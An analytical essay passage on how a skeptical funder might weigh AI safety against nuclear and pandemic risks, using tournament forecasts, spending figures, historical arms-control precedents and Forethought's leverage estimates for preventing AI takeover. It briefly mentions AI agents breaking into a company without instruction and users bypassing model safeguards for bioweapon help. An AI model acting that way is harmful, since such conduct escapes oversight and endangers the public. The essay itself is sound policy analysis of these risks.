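The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best source for comparing the three dangers because the same superforecasters estimated all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who explained their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The institute asked about pandemics in a separate survey because it worried that discussing pandemics might spread dangerous ideas.

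The table combines AI results from Hadshar, nuclear results from the Forecasting Research Institute and pandemic results from Williams. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The specialists are experts in the relevant danger. The last column gives the estimates in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including by extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

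| Danger | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, specialists | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Pandemics, engineered or natural | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% | 3.3% |

The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Many forecasters doubted that a nuclear war could kill everyone, because some people live in places nobody would target, such as remote Pacific islands. The specialists put the chance of catastrophe at 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear weapons. That 8% works out at about 0.1% a year, the same rate as in the treaty example.

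Which danger matters more therefore depends partly on how much worse extinction is than a disaster most people survive. Suppose a catastrophe that stops short of extinction kills a fifth of humanity on average. The superforecasters' figures imply an expected loss of about 0.7% of humanity from AI and 0.9% from nuclear weapons, so Tom could rank either one first if he counts every death equally and ignores future generations. With the specialists' figures, AI is more than twice as bad, at about 4.8% compared with 2.0%. If he cares a lot about future generations, AI comes first on both sets of figures.

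Other forecasts show the same pattern. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, which collects predictions from Metaculus, put the chance of AI nearly wiping out humanity by 2100 at 1.56% in its 2022 figures, compared with 0.07% for biotechnology. But familiar dangers get much higher probabilities when forecasters consider smaller disasters. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, estimated a 23% chance that war would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade, and a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would.

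The timing of AI risk supports the skeptic's case more than its size does. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2.5 times as likely by 2050, and 1.9 times as likely by 2100. This is roughly what we would expect if nuclear war is a state risk, present every year, and AGI is a transition risk that probably comes later. On these figures, a government that cares mainly about the next few years would have good reason to put nuclear war first.

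But the forecasts are from 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about an AI catastrophe on the same scale under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. If progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

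In the slow case, which is closer to what Tom expects, the median expert attributes about 30% of the total risk of catastrophe this century to AI, compared with 67% in the rapid case. So someone with a long timeline should probably think that other dangers together are more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than AI is. This supports premise 5, but 30% is far too large a share to justify spending almost nothing on AI safety.

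Ord's estimate is also a problem for the skeptic because it doesn't depend on a short timeline. Shulman and Thornley explain that his 10% comes from a 50% chance of AGI by 2120 and a 20% risk of existential catastrophe if it arrives. His timeline in 2020 was therefore longer than Tom's is now, yet he thought AI was three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics and a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. He ranked AI first because of that 20% risk. If he had used Tom's 5%, his estimate for AI would have been 2.5%, slightly below his estimate for pandemics.

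None of these estimates is reliable enough to settle a close comparison. Only 13 nuclear specialists and 7 biorisk specialists gave the estimates in the table, and the institute recruited some of its experts through groups that work on existential risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely brought the specialists and superforecasters closer to agreement. Wording also matters. As a commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages.

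The comparison between dangers may be more reliable than the figures themselves. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics. If this is because some people give high numbers for everything, much of the error cancels out when Tom divides one of a person's estimates by another. But the error doesn't cancel out if people misjudge one danger in particular, which is easiest to do with a technology that doesn't exist yet.

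### What each cause receives

Spending more on a large danger may do little good if it already gets plenty of money. The US Department of Energy received about $2.5 billion for nuclear nonproliferation in 2023. The Biden administration's 2023 budget asked for $88.2 billion over five years for biological threats, or about $17.6 billion a year, though this was a request, not actual spending. The table divides these sums, and the philanthropic grants expected for AI safety in 2026, by the superforecasters' estimates of each risk by 2100.

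| Danger | Yearly sum | Per percentage point of catastrophe risk | Per percentage point of extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $1.85 billion | $0.9 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Nuclear weapons | $2.5 billion | $0.6 billion | $34 billion |
| Pandemics | $17.6 billion | $9.8 billion | $1,470 billion |

AI safety looks badly underfunded if Tom cares mainly about extinction. If he cares about all catastrophes, it gets slightly more money per unit of risk than work on nuclear weapons risk does. But the sums don't cover the same kinds of spending. The AI figure leaves out spending by the laboratories, and the nuclear figure covers only one department in one country. The pandemic money would also help against outbreaks that kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

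The totals also don't show how little some useful organisations receive. Ord's book puts the annual budget for the Biological Weapons Convention at $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's restaurant costs to run. He recommends raising it to $80 million, which is less than a twentieth of this year's expected AI safety grants. Private donors probably give only tens of millions of dollars a year to nuclear security, and the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. A philanthropist could fairly argue that nuclear security is now much more neglected than AI safety.

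Average spending doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose the first $2 billion of a nuclear budget pays for guards at every store of enriched uranium. The average dollar then does a lot of good, but another million might only add a second fence. Jones's formula reflects this by multiplying the risk by the effectiveness of spending. A 0.1% risk deserves about the same budget as a 1% risk if an extra 1% of spending cuts the smaller risk by 0.1% of its size and the larger one by 0.01%.

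The tournament's forecasters seem to have thought this way. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. When it asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers, the superforecasters ended up ranking nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests they thought work on AI risk should get less money overall than work on nuclear risk, but was further below the funding it should have.

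The superforecasters might answer differently now. Expected grants for AI safety more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, so the most promising projects of 2022 may already have money. Tom can't assume that AI safety is still the best place for an extra dollar just because the superforecasters thought so four years ago.

The size of a danger is a poor guide to how much should be spent on it, because some protective measures cost far more than others. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost roughly $320 billion over ten years, with about $300 billion for biological threats and only about $10 billion each for nuclear weapons and AI. This doesn't mean they think pandemics are 30 times as dangerous. Monitoring wastewater across the United States for new pathogens would cost an estimated $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, whereas taking nuclear missiles off high alert costs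 very little.

Some of the nuclear measures are cheap because they require a political decision more than money. A president could take missiles off high alert tomorrow, but might refuse however much a donor spent on the issue. Shulman and Thornley also warn that experts disagree about what the nuclear proposals would do. More money might still help by paying for research or diplomacy, but a donor shouldn't expect nuclear risk to fall in proportion to the budget.

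Pandemic preparation has the strongest case of the three because it doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented events. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. They think their proposed measures would reduce the risk by at least that much and cost less than $32 billion a year, so the measures would be worth funding even if they never prevented a larger disaster. Nobody can make a similar argument about AGI, because there has been no AGI catastrophe from which to estimate the cost or frequency.

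So premise 5 is fairly convincing for pandemic preparation and less so for nuclear weapons. It still doesn't show that AI safety should get only a few million dollars. A government that funded the whole package would spend about $1 billion a year on AI. To justify so little, Tom would have to think that the best AI projects are worse than all the other measures in the package, which total hundreds of billions of dollars, not just the best of them.

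### Whether people have acted in time before

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to control nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to build one, but he could do very little alone. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, and assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939, he asked other physicists not to publish their work on chain reactions, but a French group published anyway. From 1940, American physicists kept more of their results secret, which may have slowed the German project slightly.

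Governments were slow to agree on controls for nuclear weapons after the Second World War. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Britain, France and China had also tested bombs by 1964. Countries did not agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima.

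The treaty came after the arms race had begun, but it helped stop many more countries from joining. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. It is hard to know how much credit the treaty deserves, because American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also gave those countries less reason to build a bomb.

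The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that an early agreement can fail if nobody can check whether countries comply. It banned biological weapons, which countries had developed but hardly used since the Second World War. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. The convention had no inspectors, so other countries couldn't easily prove a violation. Preparation in the 1960s might have helped if it had produced a method of laboratory inspection that both sides would accept.

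Biologists acted much faster when they learned to combine DNA from different species. The technique was only about two years old when leading researchers called for a pause on some experiments in 1974. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its likely danger. The American government turned this approach into guidelines in 1976. The experiments proved safer than many had feared, so we can't tell whether the precautions prevented a disaster.

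Asilomar supports Hanson's case for waiting. The scientists waited until they had a real technique, understood it well enough to write sensible rules, and acted before anything went badly wrong. They didn't need experts to have started preparing in the 1940s. But their job was easier than controlling AGI would be, because few laboratories could do the experiments and nobody was about to make a fortune from them.

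The nuclear history is more worrying for someone who wants to put off work on AI safety. A country that wanted a bomb needed reactors or enrichment plants, which take years to build, and governments still took 23 years, from 1945 to 1968, to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Anyone who steals a trained AI model can copy it in hours. If AGI is dangerous and as easy to copy, people won't have two decades to negotiate after it arrives. The case for starting early is therefore stronger for international agreements than for technical fixes to a design nobody knows yet. Work on agreements is unlikely to cost very much, though, because nuclear control was held back by politics rather than a shortage of money.

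### AI that helps people make biological weapons

Under Premise 5, efforts to reduce the dangers of biological weapons and AI compete for the same money, but some work reduces both dangers. To help someone who wants to kill people but lacks the skill to make a virus, AI only needs to give good advice about biology. It can do that without being able to do nearly every job. That danger doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, so Tom and Mara have no reason to disagree about it.

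The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. If those annual risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% and 14%, respectively.

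Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers mean the yearly risk rose fivefold sooner than most of them expected.

It is hard to know whether the risk rose that much. Growing a virus in a laboratory is different from answering questions about failed experiments, because a beginner may not notice what has gone wrong. The experts may also have linked the test to such a large increase in risk because they imagined that any AI able to pass it would be far more capable in other ways too. A few years without an epidemic wouldn't settle the question, since even with a risk of 1.5% a year, there is a 96% chance of three years without one.

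*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past attacks, expert judgment and comparisons with similar events to estimate the danger from a lone terrorist. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report puts the damage at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion.

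Another version, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with 12,000 more expected deaths a year and damage of about $100 billion. The uncertainty in both versions matters more than the gap between them, because so few terrorists have seriously tried to cause an epidemic that researchers have little to extrapolate from. But the estimates don't have to be accurate to justify a substantial budget. If the expected damage is $120 billion a year, a programme that costs $1 billion a year pays for itself by preventing less than 1% of it. If the true damage is a tenth of that, the programme has to prevent about 8% to break even.

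Unlike with AGI, people can already name measures that would probably work against biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. With that same capability, the forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. These are only forecasts, and the first measure is much harder to enforce once anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards.

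Tom could therefore spend heavily on part of AI safety without changing his mind about AGI. He could also call the same spending biosecurity, which would make him look like a supporter of premise 5. Screening DNA orders protects against terrorists whether they learned biology from a chatbot or at a university, and it might also make it harder for a hostile AGI to get a virus. But *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* suggests he shouldn't spend the whole budget for present-day AI on biology. Experts thought there was a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They more often expected this to come from cyberattacks or failures in critical infrastructure than from people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

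## What to fund when the horizon is long

Tom has good reasons to pay for protection against the harm AI can already do. It is harder to decide what to fund now to prepare for an AGI that probably won't exist until the 2070s. Nobody can examine that AGI yet, and whatever he funds has to stay useful for decades or lead to something that does.

### Research into whether AGI would be dangerous

In *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, Bouchard wants to fund researchers who investigate AGI from scratch. They would ask which technologies might lead to it, whether anyone can predict when it will arrive, and whether its goals would be like ours. They would publish in reputable peer-reviewed journals, and agreeing with the AI safety community would neither help nor hurt their chances of a grant.

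She thinks the case for imminent, dangerous AGI rests mostly on philosophical arguments, opinions and impressions of how much chatbots have improved. If researchers with no prior commitment found a real danger, more people would believe them. Tom should want this research for his own sake too, because his 5% estimate of the conditional risk is a guess.

The search for dangerous asteroids is an imperfect model for AI safety research. An asteroid that will hit Earth in 2076 is already orbiting the Sun, so astronomers can find it and work out its path decades ahead. If they search most of the sky and find nothing, the danger is lower than they feared. AGI's properties may stay hidden until somebody has nearly built it, so finding nothing is much less reassuring.

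Suppose a ten-year research programme has a 20% chance of finding clear evidence of danger if AGI will cause a catastrophe, and a 2% chance of finding such evidence by mistake if AGI will be harmless. If the programme finds nothing, Tom should lower his 5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe only to about 4.1%. If a survey with a 90% chance of finding the danger and no false alarms had found nothing, he should have lowered it from 5% to about 0.5%.

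If the programme finds evidence of danger, Bouchard's 5% estimate rises to about 34%. That possibility makes the research worth funding. But he also says that funding should stay low if evidence of risk doesn't accumulate, which treats an unsuccessful search for AGI's dangers as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

Volcanoes are a closer comparison. Nobody knows which ones will erupt in 2076, but instruments can detect signs shortly before an eruption. Volcanologists learned to read those signs from earlier eruptions, though, and there has never been an AGI. A few weeks' warning is also enough time to evacuate a town, but not to do twenty years of research.

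In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a broader programme for skeptics. They expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier technologies. They want more research on risks, including studies that people with opposing views design together. They also want governments to judge every AI policy partly by how much evidence it produces. For instance, letting anyone download a model helps outside researchers study it, while keeping it on a company's servers makes it easier to see how people use it.

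They also list policies that should help whatever happens with AI, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. Tom can support all of these without deciding when he expects AGI. They are more cautious about encouraging competition through open model releases, because this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still go ahead, while staying ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

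### Projects that take years to pay off

Ord lists several kinds of work that can be very valuable but take years: founding a research field or organisation, building a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, training students, and rising through the ranks of government. Most of these look unpromising to anyone who considers only the next three years.

Toby Ord used to think it was too late to write another book about the risks, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he allows that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value because transformative AI could arrive first. That is a small loss if the project would otherwise achieve ten times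 as much as the alternative.

Tom loses much less than Ord. A twenty-year project has an 87% chance of finishing before AGI on Tom's timeline, compared with 19% on Mara's if her curve has the same spread. Ord thinks somebody should prepare for each plausible period, though each person can specialise. Tom is well suited to fund the slowest projects because people like Mara have good reasons not to.

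Ord's reason for founding a new field now, rather than waiting until 2050, is that fields and movements can grow by themselves. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, Ord didn't know what the political scientist Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", but hundreds of people now work in that field.

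A field founded in 2027 has to last 49 years to help with an AGI built in 2076. A researcher who finishes training in 2027 at age 27 will be 76 by then. A funder should therefore prefer professorships, textbooks and journals, which help produce later generations of researchers. At a 4% return, $5 million pays for a $200,000-a-year post indefinitely, and whoever holds it can change topics as AI changes.

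Ord also favors research on verifying treaties. He told Wiblin that when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were destroying nuclear bombers, they ended up sawing the planes in half and pulling the halves apart where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks ideas like this take a long time to find, and that many people who dismiss verification for AI have thought about it for less than a day. A few dozen people could work on the problem for decades at little cost.

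A long horizon makes some work less valuable. Nine years before Ord wrote *Broad Timelines*, there were no large language models or transformers, the networks behind them. So he would put less effort into projects that depend on the details of today's world, pleasing the people who currently run companies and governments, and following daily AI news. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, thinks detailed plans that rely on existing techniques also lose value. It thinks outreach to students, support for politicians in junior offices and a stronger AI safety community in China become more valuable.

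### Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Ord shows that slow projects can be worthwhile across a wide range of AGI dates, but not which dates a funder should prepare for. Forethought addresses that question by comparing leverage, or how much a given effort would improve the outcome if AGI arrived on a particular date. It considers worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The last date is 19 years away, so the figures cover only the early part of Tom's timeline.

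Some work makes an AI takeover less likely, and its value is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Other work makes that future better, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

The two authors, Mia and Will, each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover, where 1 means a future close to the best possible. Each percentage applies only if the conditions in the rows above it hold. Mia's figure comes first.

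| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tiny group doesn't seize nearly all power | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| People develop those values well and reach good compromises | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
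| Published value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

The authors disagree about the value of the future by up to a factor of five, but only the comparison between dates matters here. Preventing a takeover is worth 1.3 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 on Mia's figures and 1.5 times as much on Will's. It is also worth 1.9 or 1.6 times as much in 2035 as in 2045. (Mia's 2045 percentages actually multiply to about 0.16, which lowers the 1.9 to about 1.75.)

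The future looks worse if AGI arrives in 2027 mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power, and worse if it arrives in 2045 mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, have more influence. Predicting the relative power of countries twenty years ahead is hard, and predicting it for 2076 would be almost pure guesswork.

2027 is therefore the better target only for someone who can reduce takeover risk by 30% to 50% more if AGI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because starting organisations and training new staff takes time, so AGI could arrive with tens of billions of dollars unspent. With more time, funders could build up gradually and might eventually pay for large numbers of AI workers to do safety research.

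Forethought concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage if AGI is 2 to 10 years away. Within that range, direct work has more leverage if AGI comes sooner, and funding has more if it comes later. Work to improve the future in other ways has the most leverage if AGI is more than 10 years away, because the world is then more likely to avoid a takeover by default. Governments will have had longer to prepare, and AI will probably improve more slowly at the critical stage. But today's systems may be unusually easy to teach human values because they learn from human writing, and a later design might lack this advantage.

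The authors call many of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say that 2027 could easily have come first if they had made the estimates on another day. Before doing the calculation, they had expected 2045 to look best. They care more about the general point that preventing a takeover is worth more if the rest of the future is likely to go well.

Leverage also leaves out how likely each date is. Under Tom's lognormal timeline, which has a 50-year median, AGI has a 0.2% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 6% chance in the following 10, and a 13% chance in the 10 after that. AGI is about thirty times as likely to arrive in the middle period as in the first, so Tom has little reason to spend much on AGI arriving in 2027, even if a dollar has more effect there. It is twice as likely to arrive in the last period as in the middle one, which roughly offsets the lower value of success in 2045. He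 should take both of these later periods seriously, but he also thinks there is an 81% chance that AGI will come later still.

### What Tom's list costs

The table sorts the main kinds of work by how long they take and how much they depend on current AI designs. The lead times and the last column are rough judgements.

| Kind of work | Lead time | Dependence on present designs | Value for an AGI in 2076 |
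|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing today's models | Months to 2 years | Very high | Low, apart from experience gained |
| Influencing today's AI companies | Months to 3 years | Very high | Very low |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 1 to 3 years | Moderate | Low, since tests need replacing |
| Interpretability | 3 to 10 years | High | Low to moderate |
| Academic inquiry into AGI's dangers | 3 to 10 years | Low | Moderate |
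| Incident reporting and government expertise | 2 to 10 years | Low | Moderate |
| Training researchers and founding fields | 5 to 15 years | Low if the training is broad | High if the field replaces its members |
| Foundational research | 10 to 20 years | Low | Very uncertain |
| Treaties and verification | 10 to 25 years | Moderate, since some methods rely on today's chips | High |
| Defences against engineered pandemics | 1 to 10 years | None | Moderate, and high before then |

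Tom might fund 600 people, leaving pandemic defences to a separate budget. Of these, 100 would do Bouchard's research, 250 would do foundational work and train others, 100 would work on treaties and government expertise, and 50 would investigate incidents. The other 100 would work on current models, both in case AGI comes early and because researchers learn from real systems.

At $200,000 each, Tom's 600 people would cost $120 million a year. A higher figure may be more realistic, since philanthropic grants in 2025 came to about $500,000 for each person working in the field. At that rate, the 600 people would cost $300 million a year, which is 40 to 100 times Bouchard's starting budget but only 6% to 16% of the grants that funders expect to make in 2026.

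Suppose Tom takes the higher figure and spends $3 billion over ten years. On Shulman and Thornley's method, $10 billion was worthwhile if it removed about 1/1,450 of his 5% risk of catastrophe fifty years from now, so $3 billion would be worthwhile if it removed about 1/4,800. That assumes the catastrophe kills a little over half of humanity. If it killed everyone, removing about 1/9,000 would be enough. Bouchard would probably keep the 100 people doing her research and cut the other 500. Even those 100 would cost $20 million a year, more than the "low millions" she proposes.

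### When to spend more

Tom's $120 million to $300 million is a base budget for when nothing alarming has happened. He also has to decide what would make him raise it, and by how much.

Bouchard gives two reasons to increase funding: more evidence of danger, or more knowledge that people could use to reduce it. For the second, Tom could promise to double his spending on technical research once most specialists, including those who used to disagree, agree on roughly how engineers will build AGI. For evidence of danger, he could watch whether serious incidents increase faster than AI use. He could also list a few things he is confident AI won't do in the next ten years, such as running a long research project without human help, and raise the whole budget fivefold if outside examiners confirm that AI has done two of them.

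A funder has to avoid setting conditions for increasing spending that will be met whatever happens. He might give research more money if today's safety fixes keep working on new models, because the research seems to be working, and also if they stop working, because the danger seems to be growing. Either response is sensible alone, but together they guarantee an increase.

Forecasts alone are a poor reason to change funding because they change too often. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that many experts had lengthened their timelines over the previous year, but that opinion was already shifting back by the time he released a video explaining why they had. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. A funder who followed every such change would hire researchers one year and dismiss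 them the next.

The conditions for spending more can also be met before anyone has agreed what they mean. If a skeptic had written in 2020 that AI agents breaking into a real company without being told to would justify more spending, the attack on Hugging Face in July would have met that condition. Bouchard named no condition, so it is hard to say whether her budget should now be larger.

### False alarms and missed alarms

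A false alarm wastes money, but that may be acceptable. Suppose Tom's base budget is $200 million a year and an alarm raises it to $1 billion for three years, which costs an extra $2.4 billion. If the danger is real, the extra work lowers the chance of everyone dying by 0.001 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $34 billion to Americans alone, so Tom should respond even if only one alarm in fourteen is real. If the work would achieve only a tenth as much, about seven in ten alarms would have to be real. The share of false alarms he accepts should therefore depend on whether good projects are ready.

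False alarms also damage trust. Ord worries that if AGI takes another nine years, people may dismiss everyone who warned about it. He suggests avoiding claims that would look discredited if AGI comes late. Tom can help by funding people who publish probabilities instead of dates and by ending each funding increase after three years unless the evidence still supports it.

Missed alarms may be the bigger problem, because the companies that see the evidence first don't always have to share it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research organisation LawAI, points out important limits in Europe's duty to report serious AI incidents. It illustrates the risk of underreporting with two cases from 2026, a May incident involving the software-sharing service RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. If Tom's trigger counts only the incidents he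 reads about, a low count could be due to safer AI or to more secrecy.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate, more information about how companies use AI internally, and governments that can respond before the next major incident. This work belongs in the base budget because a reporting system can't raise the alarm if Tom waits for the alarm before funding it.

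*Radical Optionality* argues that governments will need years to build the institutions to govern transformative AI, so they can't wait until it exists to start. The paper assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, which Tom may not accept, but its argument applies just as well to AGI in the 2040s.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to some emergency powers. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) describes an essay in which they set out the downsides of extraordinary intervention and argue that better ordinary policymaking would also help with every later technology. Tom can fund expertise and reporting whether or not they are right.

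### How fast the field can grow

More funding is useful only if there are people to spend it on. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 people in policy and other non-technical work. Its 2022 edition estimated 300 and 100. The total grew about 40% a year, although some of this growth came from counting more organisations.

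A curve fitted to technical staff numbers since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year, while non-technical staff grew at about 30%. The 21% is probably too low, because the method assumes each organisation has always been its present size. It counts Google DeepMind, for example, as having 30 safety researchers from 2010 onward. The current total may also be too low. One commenter noticed that each edition revised the earlier numbers upward and suggested the true figure might be 50% to 100% higher.

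These rates are close to the 10% to 25% that Forethought uses for its own community's resources. The forum copy of its note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* cites an estimate that the number of people in effective altruism grew 10% to 20% a year from 2015 to 2020. A larger budget may not make a field grow much faster, because experienced researchers have to supervise new ones.

A commenter on the headcount analysis wrote that the Human Genome Project involved about 3,000 researchers, but the figure came from ChatGPT and is only a rough guide. If AI safety needed the same number, the time to reach it would depend heavily on how many people already worked in the field.

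| People at the start | Years to reach 3,000 at 21% a year | Years to reach 3,000 at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 17 |
| 100 | 18 | 10 |
| 600 | 8 | 5 |

Researchers could also move from neighbouring fields, which might shorten these times considerably in an emergency. They would still need guidance from people who knew the problems well, and funders would need people to choose projects. Raising Tom's budget from $200 million to $1 billion would take about 27 more grantmakers if each directed the $30 million a year that Coefficient expects of a new hire.

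Hanson's group of 10 to 100 people might be large enough to notice that AGI was coming. With ten years' warning, a field of 600 people could grow to 3,000 at either growth rate. A field of 100 would only just reach 3,000 at the faster rate, and a field of 10 would have fewer than 300 people when AGI arrived.
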